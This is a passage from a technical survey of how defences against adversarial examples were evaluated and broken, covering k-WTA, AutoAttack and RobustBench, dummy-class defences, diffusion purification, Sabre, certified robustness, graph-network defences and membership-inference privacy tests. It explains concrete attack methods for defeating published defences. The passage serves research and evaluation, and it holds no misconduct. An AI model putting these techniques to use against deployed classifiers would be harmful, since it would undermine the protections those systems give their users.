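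The rows come from different datasets and budgets, so they show how far each result moved and are no use for ranking the defences.

Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the less likely labels, is a clear case of too little search. Tripling the step size alone reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. A tester following the doubling rule would have stopped there, but three starts per image lowered accuracy to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the boundary towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

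### k-Winners-Take-All

Most of the defences in the 2018 study had hidden their gradients by accident, but Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradients. They asked whether one could design a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". In the decomposition of a measured gain, this comes close to aiming directly for the attack's shortfall.

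Ordinary networks pass each layer's outputs through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The k-Winners-Take-All function (k-WTA) keeps the $k$ largest values of the whole layer and sets all others to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } \mathbf y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer outputs 0.50 and 0.49, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −2 and adds the results. With ReLU, the sum is 0.02, and it falls to −0.02 if a small change to the image raises the second output to 0.51. k-WTA with $k=1$ keeps only the larger output, so the same change makes the sum jump from 1.00 to −1.02. The gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it, because it describes only how the sum varies while the first output remains the larger. In a deep network, each jump causes others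 in later layers.

Xiao and colleagues proved that wide layers with random weights change their set of winners after very small changes to the input. They argued that smooth approximations, such as those used in BPDA, would not help an attacker either, because the errors would build up from layer to layer. They explained that training still works because the jumps are sparse when the weights change rather than the image. k-WTA networks beat ReLU networks in all their tests. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, they claimed an accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained k-WTA network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

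The attacks behind these figures took 20 to 40 steps and ran only once per image. For an attack without gradients, Xiao's team used images transferred from an independently trained copy of the model, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly internally, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. They also noticed that some of the attacks in Xiao's paper minimised the $\ell_2$ distance although the score used $\ell_\infty$. Such attacks should have done much worse than $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but they came within a few points.

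Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. A plot of the logits near a clean image explained why: they stayed on a level plateau, then flipped to another after changes far smaller than the budget. The team therefore stopped asking for the slope at a point and estimated the average slope of a whole neighbourhood. Up to a constant factor, the formula in their paper is

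$$g(x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j),\,y\big),\qquad \delta_j\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2\big)$$

with $M=20{,}000$ random perturbations, drawn in pairs of opposite sign, and $\sigma=8/255$. (Their text also speaks of estimating gradients from finite differences, as SPSA does. The distinction matters on a perfect staircase, where every gradient is zero and so is their average, while differences in height still show which way is up.) After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0% on the ordinary k-WTA network and 0.16% on the adversarially trained one.

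That is two million samples per image, whereas the original attacks computed 20 to 40 gradients. The result refutes the claim under test even if no real attacker would use so many samples. The claim was that the network classifies half the images correctly under any permitted change, but for nearly all of those images, some permitted change makes the network misclassify them.

### The same attack on the baseline

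Tramèr and colleagues conclude from this result that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse. After adversarial training, the same network design keeps over 40% accuracy with ReLU and almost none with k-WTA. But the 40% figure comes from standard attacks. A strict comparison would also require running the 20,000-sample attack on the ReLU network, and they give no figure for that.

In this case the omission is probably harmless, because SPSA is closely related to the new attack and found almost nothing on Uesato's adversarially trained network that PGD had missed. In general, though, using a stronger attack on only the new defence can greatly exaggerate how far it falls behind the baseline. On Tiny ImageNet, full adversarial training scored 25.5% under the short attack, and the released logit-pairing model scored 3.6% under the long one, a difference of 21.9 points. When both models faced the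 long attack, the difference was 12.7 points.

Running the strong attack on an undefended model also shows whether the attack works at all, and what score means "no protection". Several of the thirteen case studies include such a reference point:

- The sparse Fourier transform compresses an image before classifying it. Fooling the defended network took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, and an undefended network about 15.
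- The speech detector compares the transcript of a whole recording with that of its first part. An attacker needed a median distortion of 46 on a 16-bit scale, against 41 without the detector.
- Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the outputs. The defended network kept 43.9%, and the network underneath it 42.5% in the original paper's own test.

Even the remaining 1.4 points are doubtful for mixup inference, because the two figures came from different attacks and Tramèr and colleagues expected more attack steps to lower the 43.9%.

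Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, compared nine defences, including k-WTA, The Odds are Odd and error-correcting codes, with an undefended network. The attackers could not see the parameters. The adaptive attacker crafted its attacks on a substitute model trained on the defence's outputs, as Papernot's had in 2016. Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25%. Most therefore helped only modestly even against a weaker attacker, and the true improvements could be smaller still, because transferred attacks often fail on inputs that are still vulnerable.

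### A detector that expected the wrong kind of attack

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed to recognise adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input and watching the logits. An ordinary image should barely react, they reasoned, and an adversarial one should. For the predicted label $y$ and each other label $i$, the detector computes a quantity that splits into two parts:

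$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

It flags the input if the sum is too large for any $i$. The first term is large when noise often changes the prediction, and the second is large when the network's confidence is very high.

Existing attacks happen to fail on one part or the other. PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence, which makes $s_2$ large. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes $s_1$ large because it stops just past the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the answer. Roth's team had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with averaging over the noise (EOT), which lowers $s_1$ but does not reduce the excessive confidence.

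Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a permitted change to $x$ that matched the logits of $x_t$, by minimising $\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$. Matching ordinary logits also gives the image ordinary confidence. The detector caught 17% of these images, and a more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to limit false alarms. When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). The attack would probably fail if the detector used an adversarially trained network, whose logits are hard to imitate, but Tramèr and colleagues did not test that combination.

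### A function that changes nothing

The defence based on error-correcting codes gives each class a string of zeros and ones and trains a separate network for each position. It predicts the class whose string is closest to the networks' answers, so a few wrong answers should not change the prediction. The implementation applied an exponential function, a logarithm, another exponential and another logarithm to turn these answers into a prediction and then into a loss.

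Tramèr and colleagues compare this to adding the function $g(y)=\log(\exp(y))$. Mathematically, $g(y)=y$ and the gradient is $\exp(y)/\exp(y)=1$. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $\exp(-110)$ is zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity and the gradient is zero divided by zero. As in defensive distillation, this leaves the labels unchanged but gives the attack no usable gradient. Removing the unnecessary operations and using the Carlini–Wagner loss cut accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

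Testers could have caught this by following either of two 2019 rules, which call for removing parts of the defence and for extending the accuracy curve to larger attack budgets. The original paper included such a curve, and accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. The paper cites the curve's downward slope as evidence that the defence does not mask its gradients.

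### Can adaptive testing be automated?

Asymmetrical adversarial training was the defence that Tramèr and colleagues had expected to survive. It trains one detector per class to reject attacked images from other classes, and one version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its inventors had designed a sensible adaptive attack, which raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But an attacker can raise that score by raising all the scores equally, which changes no prediction. The attack could therefore maximise the score perfectly and still fail, so running it for more steps would not reveal the fault. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time and tried to raise its score relative to the others. It reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

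Nearly every defence in the study required a different observation to break, and the team concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". It offers an informal theorem that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops this attack and is still not robust. It also compares its hand-made attacks with AutoAttack, the best automatic tool of the time, which had been run on four of the same defences. In two cases AutoAttack only partly succeeded where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. On one of these, k-WTA, it left 18.5% accuracy. Such tools also could not be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs. Because attacks have to be adapted to each defence, the team asks others not to copy its thirteen attacks as templates.

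The theorem is narrower than the conclusion. It rules out a single fixed attack that works on every defence, but not a procedure for examining each new defence and writing an attack for it, which is what the researchers were doing by hand.

They criticise the quality of the original tests but do not claim that the techniques have no merit. ME-Net is the best evidence for that caution. It deletes random pixels, reconstructs the picture, and trains an otherwise ordinary network on the results. An attack that averaged over the randomness cut the accuracy of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%. But when the team removed the preprocessing and attacked the network alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, though an ordinary network would have been at or near zero. Unless a better attack exists, training on damaged and rebuilt pictures had apparently taught the network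 something useful.

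## 2020 to 2026: Standard attack suites and tests of whether an attack has failed

Adapting an attack to each new defence takes time and skill, and two experts may produce attacks of very different quality. While Tramèr's team were doing this by hand, Croce and Hein looked for a test that anyone could run on any image classifier without choosing any settings. They traced many poor evaluations to the fixed step size and loss function of ordinary PGD, and replaced both. Their suite, AutoAttack, became the usual way to measure robust accuracy on images.

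### How AutoAttack works

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. APGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move, and reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and it did not halve the step size there. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The long early steps explore the permitted region, and the shorter later steps refine the result. The checkpoints scale with the length of the run, so the user only has to choose the number of steps.

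The new loss function deals with a fault in cross-entropy, the loss that PGD usually maximises. When the logits are very large, the gradient of cross-entropy can become zero, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem when attacking a 2019 network by Atzmon and co-authors. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%, which APGD lowered only to 79.67% with cross-entropy but to 41.16% with the new loss.

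They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct label's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 9, 7 and 4, and the 9 belongs to the correct label, the loss is $(7-9)/(9-4)$, or −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, whereas the Carlini–Wagner loss, which amounts to the numerator alone, would go from −2 to −200. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in both subtractions. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because with the second-highest the loss would be exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero and could not guide the attack.

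AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and then nine times with a targeted form of DLR, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. It then runs FAB, which searches for the closest misclassified image instead of maximising the loss within the budget. Finally, it runs Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

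Using several different attacks is useful because each one fails badly on some network. A CIFAR-10 defence by Pang and co-authors had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of APGD and 0% under the DLR version. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, nearly all from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the defence's inventors had obtained with 180 starts of 200 steps each. Accuracy was also lower than published in all nine results for randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven.

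Some of these corrections reversed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation training, from 2019, had a reported accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, about 22 points above the 47.04% reported for Mądry's method. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 36.45%, about 8 points below the 44.04% of Mądry's network.

### RobustBench

AutoAttack then became the basis of a public leaderboard, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. A network qualifies only if its gradients are generally not zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it runs no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude the designs that had hidden their gradients in 2018, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. Each entry also needs a public paper, and its inventors must share the trained network so that the RobustBench team can test it.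 Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather score some defences reliably than score all of them and risk badly inflated results.

The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved, since a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. The warning was prompted by a k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 further points. AutoAttack's result for that network was 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut it to 7.40%. (The 0.16% that Tramèr's team reached was for a different k-WTA network.) Because further attacks can lower AutoAttack's result, each entry has two scores, one from AutoAttack and one from the best attack known.

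In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, including these:

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry's adversarial training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2021 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Leader | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

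In 2018, Athalye's team measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry's method, on the same data and with almost the same perturbation limit (0.031, or about 7.9/255). The leader's score is 27 points higher, but it comes from a stronger attack. When both networks are tested with AutoAttack, the improvement is nearly 30 points, so using the weaker 2018 result makes progress look smaller than it was.

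Better defences may account for only part of this improvement. The leading entries still mostly use forms of adversarial training, but with far larger networks and far more data. The top entry used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In other leaderboard entries, a larger network and extra data each added roughly 8 points. One 2021 method scored 58.50% with an 18-layer network and 66.10% with a much larger one, both trained with 100 million synthetic images. A 2020 method scored 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it, on the same type of network.

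Progress on the leaderboard has since stopped. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much robustness reduces clean accuracy, still counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks there in July 2026, none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), a paper on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, names the same leader. The count does not show whether researchers ran out of improvements or stopped submitting them.

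### Gains that only the suite can see

A fixed suite gives every defence the same test, which people other than the defence's inventor can repeat. RobustBench argues that adaptive attacks are too slow and by definition impossible to standardise, so it treats them as a supplement. But even the standard test varies in practice. To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks, and its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

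Because a standard attack suite is known in advance, a designer can tune a defence to it. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the leaderboard contains several defences that pass it without being any safer. Each adds a component to a network that was already robust, so the before-and-after comparison is unusually clean.

| Addition | Data | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
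|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

AutoAttack finds a gain of 1 to 5 points in every row, and the better attack finds a small loss in every row.

When one of a network's internal values lies close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small disturbances along with the gradient that an attacker would follow. The better attack is APGD with BPDA, the 2018 method of substituting a smooth function on the backward pass. The comparison is fair to both sides because, on a network without MeanSparse, BPDA has nothing to replace and reduces to plain APGD, which AutoAttack had already run on the original networks.

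A neural ODE block passes the image's features through a differential equation chosen so that small disturbances die out. RobustBench exposed the weakness of this defence by adding adversarial images made on the network without the block. These images fooled the defended network more often than an attack with full access to it had.

### Dummy classes

Errors can be larger when a defence changes which outputs count as correct. In 2024 Yanyun Wang and co-authors proposed doubling a classifier's labels so that each real class has a dummy partner. During training, clean images get the real label and attacked copies get the dummy one. If the network outputs "dummy cat" at test time, the system converts it to "cat". Their stated aim was to avoid the usual loss of accuracy on clean images by no longer forcing the network to treat an image and its attacked copy identically.

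Suppose the network gives a cat picture a score of 5 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. An ordinary attack lowers the cat score relative to the highest other score. It might reach 1 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. By the attack's own measure this is a success, as cat now trails by 3, but the system still reports "cat". With $K$ real classes, and label $y+K$ as the partner of $y$, an attack really succeeds only if

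$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i<0$$

In the example, the left side is $4-2=2$, so the attack has not succeeded. Running it longer may only push the image further into the dummy class.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that pushes down both scores. It adds the loss for the real label, with weight $\alpha$, to the loss for the dummy label, with weight $1-\alpha$, where

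$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The label with the higher score gets the larger weight. With $c=1$ and the scores above, 95% of the weight falls on dummy cat. A very large $c$ puts all the weight on the higher-scoring label, which works less well than shifting the weight gradually, probably because the other label's score can rise again. DAWA also divides the logits by the gap between the top two, for much the same reason that DLR has a denominator.

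The team attacked three networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Each combines dummy classes with a different form of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |

On the first network, DAWA did better in three steps than AutoAttack did in its complete run. DAWA also reversed AutoAttack's ranking of the three networks. The MART network looked weakest under AutoAttack but is the strongest under DAWA, and anyone using AutoAttack to choose among the three would have picked the most vulnerable one.

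Yu and colleagues did not attack matching networks without dummy classes, so their figures do not show the defence's true effect. For a rough comparison, the network that Wong and Rice trained within minutes also has 18 layers, and RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 43.21%. All three dummy-class networks score below that. Yu's team describe such defences as strategically exploiting the standard test. AutoAttack's result is wrong whatever the inventors intended, but this description may misjudge their motives.

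These networks satisfy all three of RobustBench's entry rules because their gradients exist, their outputs are repeatable, and they run no search. The rules alone therefore cannot exclude every defence for which the suite gives misleading results.

### Defences that do extra work on each image

Researchers have had to design separate attacks for defences that the rules exclude. In 2022 Croce, Hein and several co-authors examined a range of adaptive test-time defences, which adjust the image or the network for each input, for instance by running a small optimisation before making a prediction. None improved significantly on the underlying fixed network, and some made it both weaker and slower.

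Diffusion-based purification is the best-known defence of this kind. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and co-authors introduced in 2022, adds enough random noise to an image to mask the attacker's changes, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. This combines two problems from 2018 for an attacker, because the output is random and the gradient must be calculated through a very long computation. Nie's team attacked the defence with approximate gradients and reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

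A year later Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim calculated gradients through a shortened version of the purification process and averaged them over the noise. Accuracy fell to about 47%. An undefended classifier scores 0%, so purification may well provide some protection, but Mądry's method achieves similar accuracy with a single pass through the network.

### Checking the attack

Researchers found all of these errors by building better attacks. Two papers from 2022 offer ways to detect a failing attack before a better one exists.

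Maura Pintor and co-authors examined how an attack ran as well as its final score. They defined six indicators of failure that software can compute from the run, each linked to a particular fix.

| What the indicator detects | Usual repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | Substitute a smooth function (BPDA) |
| The output changes when the same input is repeated | Average over the randomness (EOT) |
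| The search passed through a successful input but returned a different one | Return the best input found |
| The loss is still improving at the last step | Run more steps or change the step size |
| The input fools the model used for the search but not the real one | Build the missing part of the defence into the attack |
| The attack fails even with no perturbation limit | Change the loss that the attack optimises |

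The third fault is a programming error that the team found in many popular attack implementations. Suppose an attack finds an image that fools the network at step 40 but ends at step 100 on one that doesn't. A program that returns only the last image will record a failure. This failure comes from the attack code rather than the defended network, and a tester can't detect the error from the final score alone.

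Roland Zimmermann and co-authors instead give the attack a problem with a known answer. For each test image, their procedure goes as follows:

1. Freeze the defended network except for its last layer.
2. Draw many random points close to the image, and others at the very edge of the perturbation budget.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels that separates the inner points from at least one of the outer ones.
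4. Run the original attack on the modified network, starting from the unaltered image.

The new network gives the unaltered image the inner label and at least one permitted alteration of it the outer label. An adversarial example therefore exists, and the attack should find one. The tester repeats this for many images and also tries random guessing, because the test means little if guesses succeed as often as the attack.

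The modified networks are built to have a true robust accuracy of zero, so any accuracy that remains after an attack is exactly the amount by which the attack falls short. No other empirical test measures this shortfall directly. Zimmermann's team applied the test to thirteen published defences that later attacks had broken. For eleven of them, the original attacks failed the test and the stronger attacks that broke the defences passed. For the other two, the test would have approved an inadequate attack. This can happen, for example, when an attack searches well through the frozen layers but uses a loss that does not suit the original output layer, which the test removes.

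### Two defences from 2024

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) points out that Sabre's published results showed that the attacks used to test it had failed. Sabre kept over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit into the same grey square. In another result, its accuracy rose from 83% without an attack to 94% under attack.

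Carlini then changed one line of the evaluation code to remove BPDA from the attack, and accuracy fell to 0%. BPDA had replaced the gradient of Sabre's image transformation with an approximation, although the real gradient was available and worked better.

According to Carlini, Sabre's inventors replied that the released code had been incomplete. They published a second version with an extra step that rounds pixel values, which their paper had not mentioned. They attributed the omission to lack of space and said the step was not fundamental to the method. Rounding destroys gradients, and this time the evaluation left out BPDA. Adding it, again with one line of code, broke the second version. After further correspondence, they sent a third version with some 300 changed lines, and Carlini broke it by disabling a single line.

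They also explained the 94% by saying that Sabre removes noise from images, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini replied that in that case an "attack" that returns the image unchanged would do more damage than the ones in the paper. His reply is sound whatever Sabre does to noise, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack can never exceed clean accuracy.

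The second case is less one-sided. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan classify several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combine predictions from several layers of the network. The design needs no adversarial training, yet it scored well under AutoAttack. Image changes made to fool it also tended to look like the target class to people, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

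Later in 2024, Jie Zhang and co-authors reported that the randomness and the voting rule were masking the gradients. Their adaptive attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Fort found that the attack code let some pixel values change by up to 160/255, twenty times the stated budget of 8/255. Zhang's team corrected the code, and accuracy under the corrected attack was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

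Most of the claimed robustness still disappeared, but the first version of the attack had exaggerated the loss. Fort maintains that the defence keeps a non-trivial part of its robustness, and that attacks within the budget often also change what a person sees. The mistake was easy to confirm because Fort only had to measure the distance between two images.

### Proofs as a lower bound

Attacks bound true robust accuracy from above, and certified robustness bounds it from below. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given image alters the network's answer. The share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy:

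$$C(f)\;\le\;R(f)\;\le\;M_A(f)$$

where $C(f)$ is the certified accuracy. The attack shortfall can then be no larger than $M_A(f)-C(f)$. For a defended network $g$ and an undefended one $f$, it also follows that

$$R(g)-R(f)\;\ge\;C(g)-M_A(f)$$

The right side is an improvement that no future attack can take away.

Interval bound propagation is one way to obtain such proofs. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values the attacker may give it, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and calculates the resulting intervals layer by layer up to the output. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no attack can succeed. The intervals are usually too wide, because the calculation ignores how values depend on each other. For example, subtracting the interval 0.4 to 0.6 from itself gives −0.2 to 0.2, even though a pixel minus itself is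 always 0. The excess width grows over many layers, so a network generally needs special training before the proof works at all.

With such training, the gap between proved accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very small. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a proved accuracy of 93.32% at a budget of 0.3, for which AutoAttack measured 93.96%. This network also withstood their attacks better than any other MNIST network they tested. A CIFAR-10 network from the same paper as the MNIST network is listed on RobustBench. At a budget of 8/255, its proved accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%. Ordinary training leaves 0% accuracy under attack, so the gain is certainly at least 32.24 points.

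The CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy is known to within half a point, but the trade-off is that it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as the leader. It ranks 92nd on the leaderboard, although the leader's true robust accuracy is known only to be below 73.71%. Croce and colleagues note that the provable robust accuracy of networks trained without certification in mind is often far too low to be informative, so they rank networks by attack results alone.

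Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It classifies many copies of an image with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added, and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $p_1$ and every other answer at most $p_2$, nothing can change the vote within a distance of

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The two probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

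A certificate also covers only its own threat model. The radius above is an $\ell_2$ distance, and an attacker who can change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255 can move the image an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, nearly three times that radius. Rotating or shifting the image usually falls outside the guarantee.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise the more basic objection that a certificate shows that a classifier's answer will stay the same for nearby inputs, but is no evidence that the answer is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for its wrong label, and a classifier that always gives the same answer has one for every image. In deployment, where the correct label is unknown, users therefore cannot rely on a certificate to distinguish a clean image from an attacked one. The team add that certificates help attackers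 search by revealing where adversarial examples can and cannot be, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

This is a strong argument against relying on a certificate to detect attacks. It is a weaker argument against using certified accuracy as a measurement, because a test set has correct labels and only correctly classified images count towards it.

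## 2021 to 2026: The same errors in defences for graphs, privacy and unlearning

Researchers also defend networks that process graphs, models that might reveal their training data, and language models meant to have unlearned dangerous knowledge. Tests of these defences repeated the mistakes of 2016 to 2018, in some cases years after image researchers had documented them. Some comparisons also failed because the undefended model was a poor baseline or the score measured the wrong thing. A better attack could not have fixed these problems.

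### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies an item using the features of that item and of the items linked to it. In Cora ML, a standard test set, the items are research papers and the links are citations. An attacker adds or deletes links, and the perturbation budget limits how many. The attack can come after training or before it, in which case the network learns from a corrupted graph.

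Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, sorted 49 published defences by type and picked seven popular ones before running any experiments. The usual test had been a transfer attack, in which testers found the links that did the most damage to an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN), then gave the same altered graph to the defended network.

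Many designers had built their defence around the typical behaviour of one such attack. Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes links between items with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to insert such links. An attacker who knows this can insert links between similar items instead. The team needed about half an hour to produce a first working attack.

SVD-GCN took them three days. It replaces the table of links, $A$, with a low-rank approximation that keeps the broad pattern and discards most of the detail, including most links that an ordinary attack adds. Gradients through this step are unstable, so the team replaced it during the search with

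$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W(A)$$

where $\delta A$ holds the attacker's changes, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W(A)$ gives more weight to links that fit the broad pattern and will therefore survive. The attack then spends its budget on those links. Changing 5% of the links after training reduced accuracy to 9%.

For attacks on the whole graph, the team scored each network by the area between its accuracy curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the links. A score of 0 means the graph is no longer useful, and 1 is perfect. Adaptive attacks lowered robustness scores by 40% on average across all settings, including attacks on single items.

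Several defences did badly with their published settings, so the team tuned them for robustness and tuned an undefended GCN in the same way. Almost half of the defences then did worse than the GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept a modest advantage in some cases. If a tester tunes only the defence, the measured gain may therefore come from the tuning rather than the defence.

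The team published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. If any of these graphs wipes out a defence's advantage, the defence has failed and nobody needs to design a new attack. Passing is much weaker evidence, as SVD-GCN shows. Suppose SVD-GCN were new and a tester had only the graphs made for the other seven networks. In the after-training setting, the most damaging set of these graphs lowers SVD-GCN's score to 0.25. The undefended GCN scores 0.21 under the attack designed for it, so SVD-GCN would look slightly better than no defence. But the attack designed for SVD-GCN lowers its score to 0.02.

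### Membership inference and the most exposed record

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on its cancer patients, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In LiRA, the strongest standard attack, the attacker trains dozens of similar models, some with the record and some without, and measures each model's confidence on it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group's confidence scores and checks which curve better matches the confidence of the model under attack. The usual score is the share of training records that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of records that were not in the training data.

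Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object that this score is an average over records. Their example is a mock defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. With 25,000 training records, that person's complete exposure adds 0.004 percentage points to the average. Adding more records makes the defence look even better, although that person is still fully exposed.

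Real models have the same problem in a milder form. Aerni and his co-authors used 20,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to calculate the attack's success on each image separately. The attack's average success was 4%, but its success on the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images were mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck". A network can fit such images only by memorising them.

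Because few testers can train 20,000 networks, the team trained 64 for each defence and planted 500 "canaries", artificial records meant to be as exposed as the most exposed real record. Mislabelled images work well as canaries for ordinary training but are useless against self-supervised learning, which mostly ignores labels, so the team used pictures from ImageNet for that case.

SELENA, another defence, needed a different kind of canary, namely mislabelled images with a duplicate in the data. SELENA trains 25 networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on the outputs that each image gets from the networks that were not trained on it. But those networks may have been trained on a near-duplicate with a wrong label, and then they pass that label on to the final network.

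| Model | Accuracy | Leakage, average record | Leakage, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
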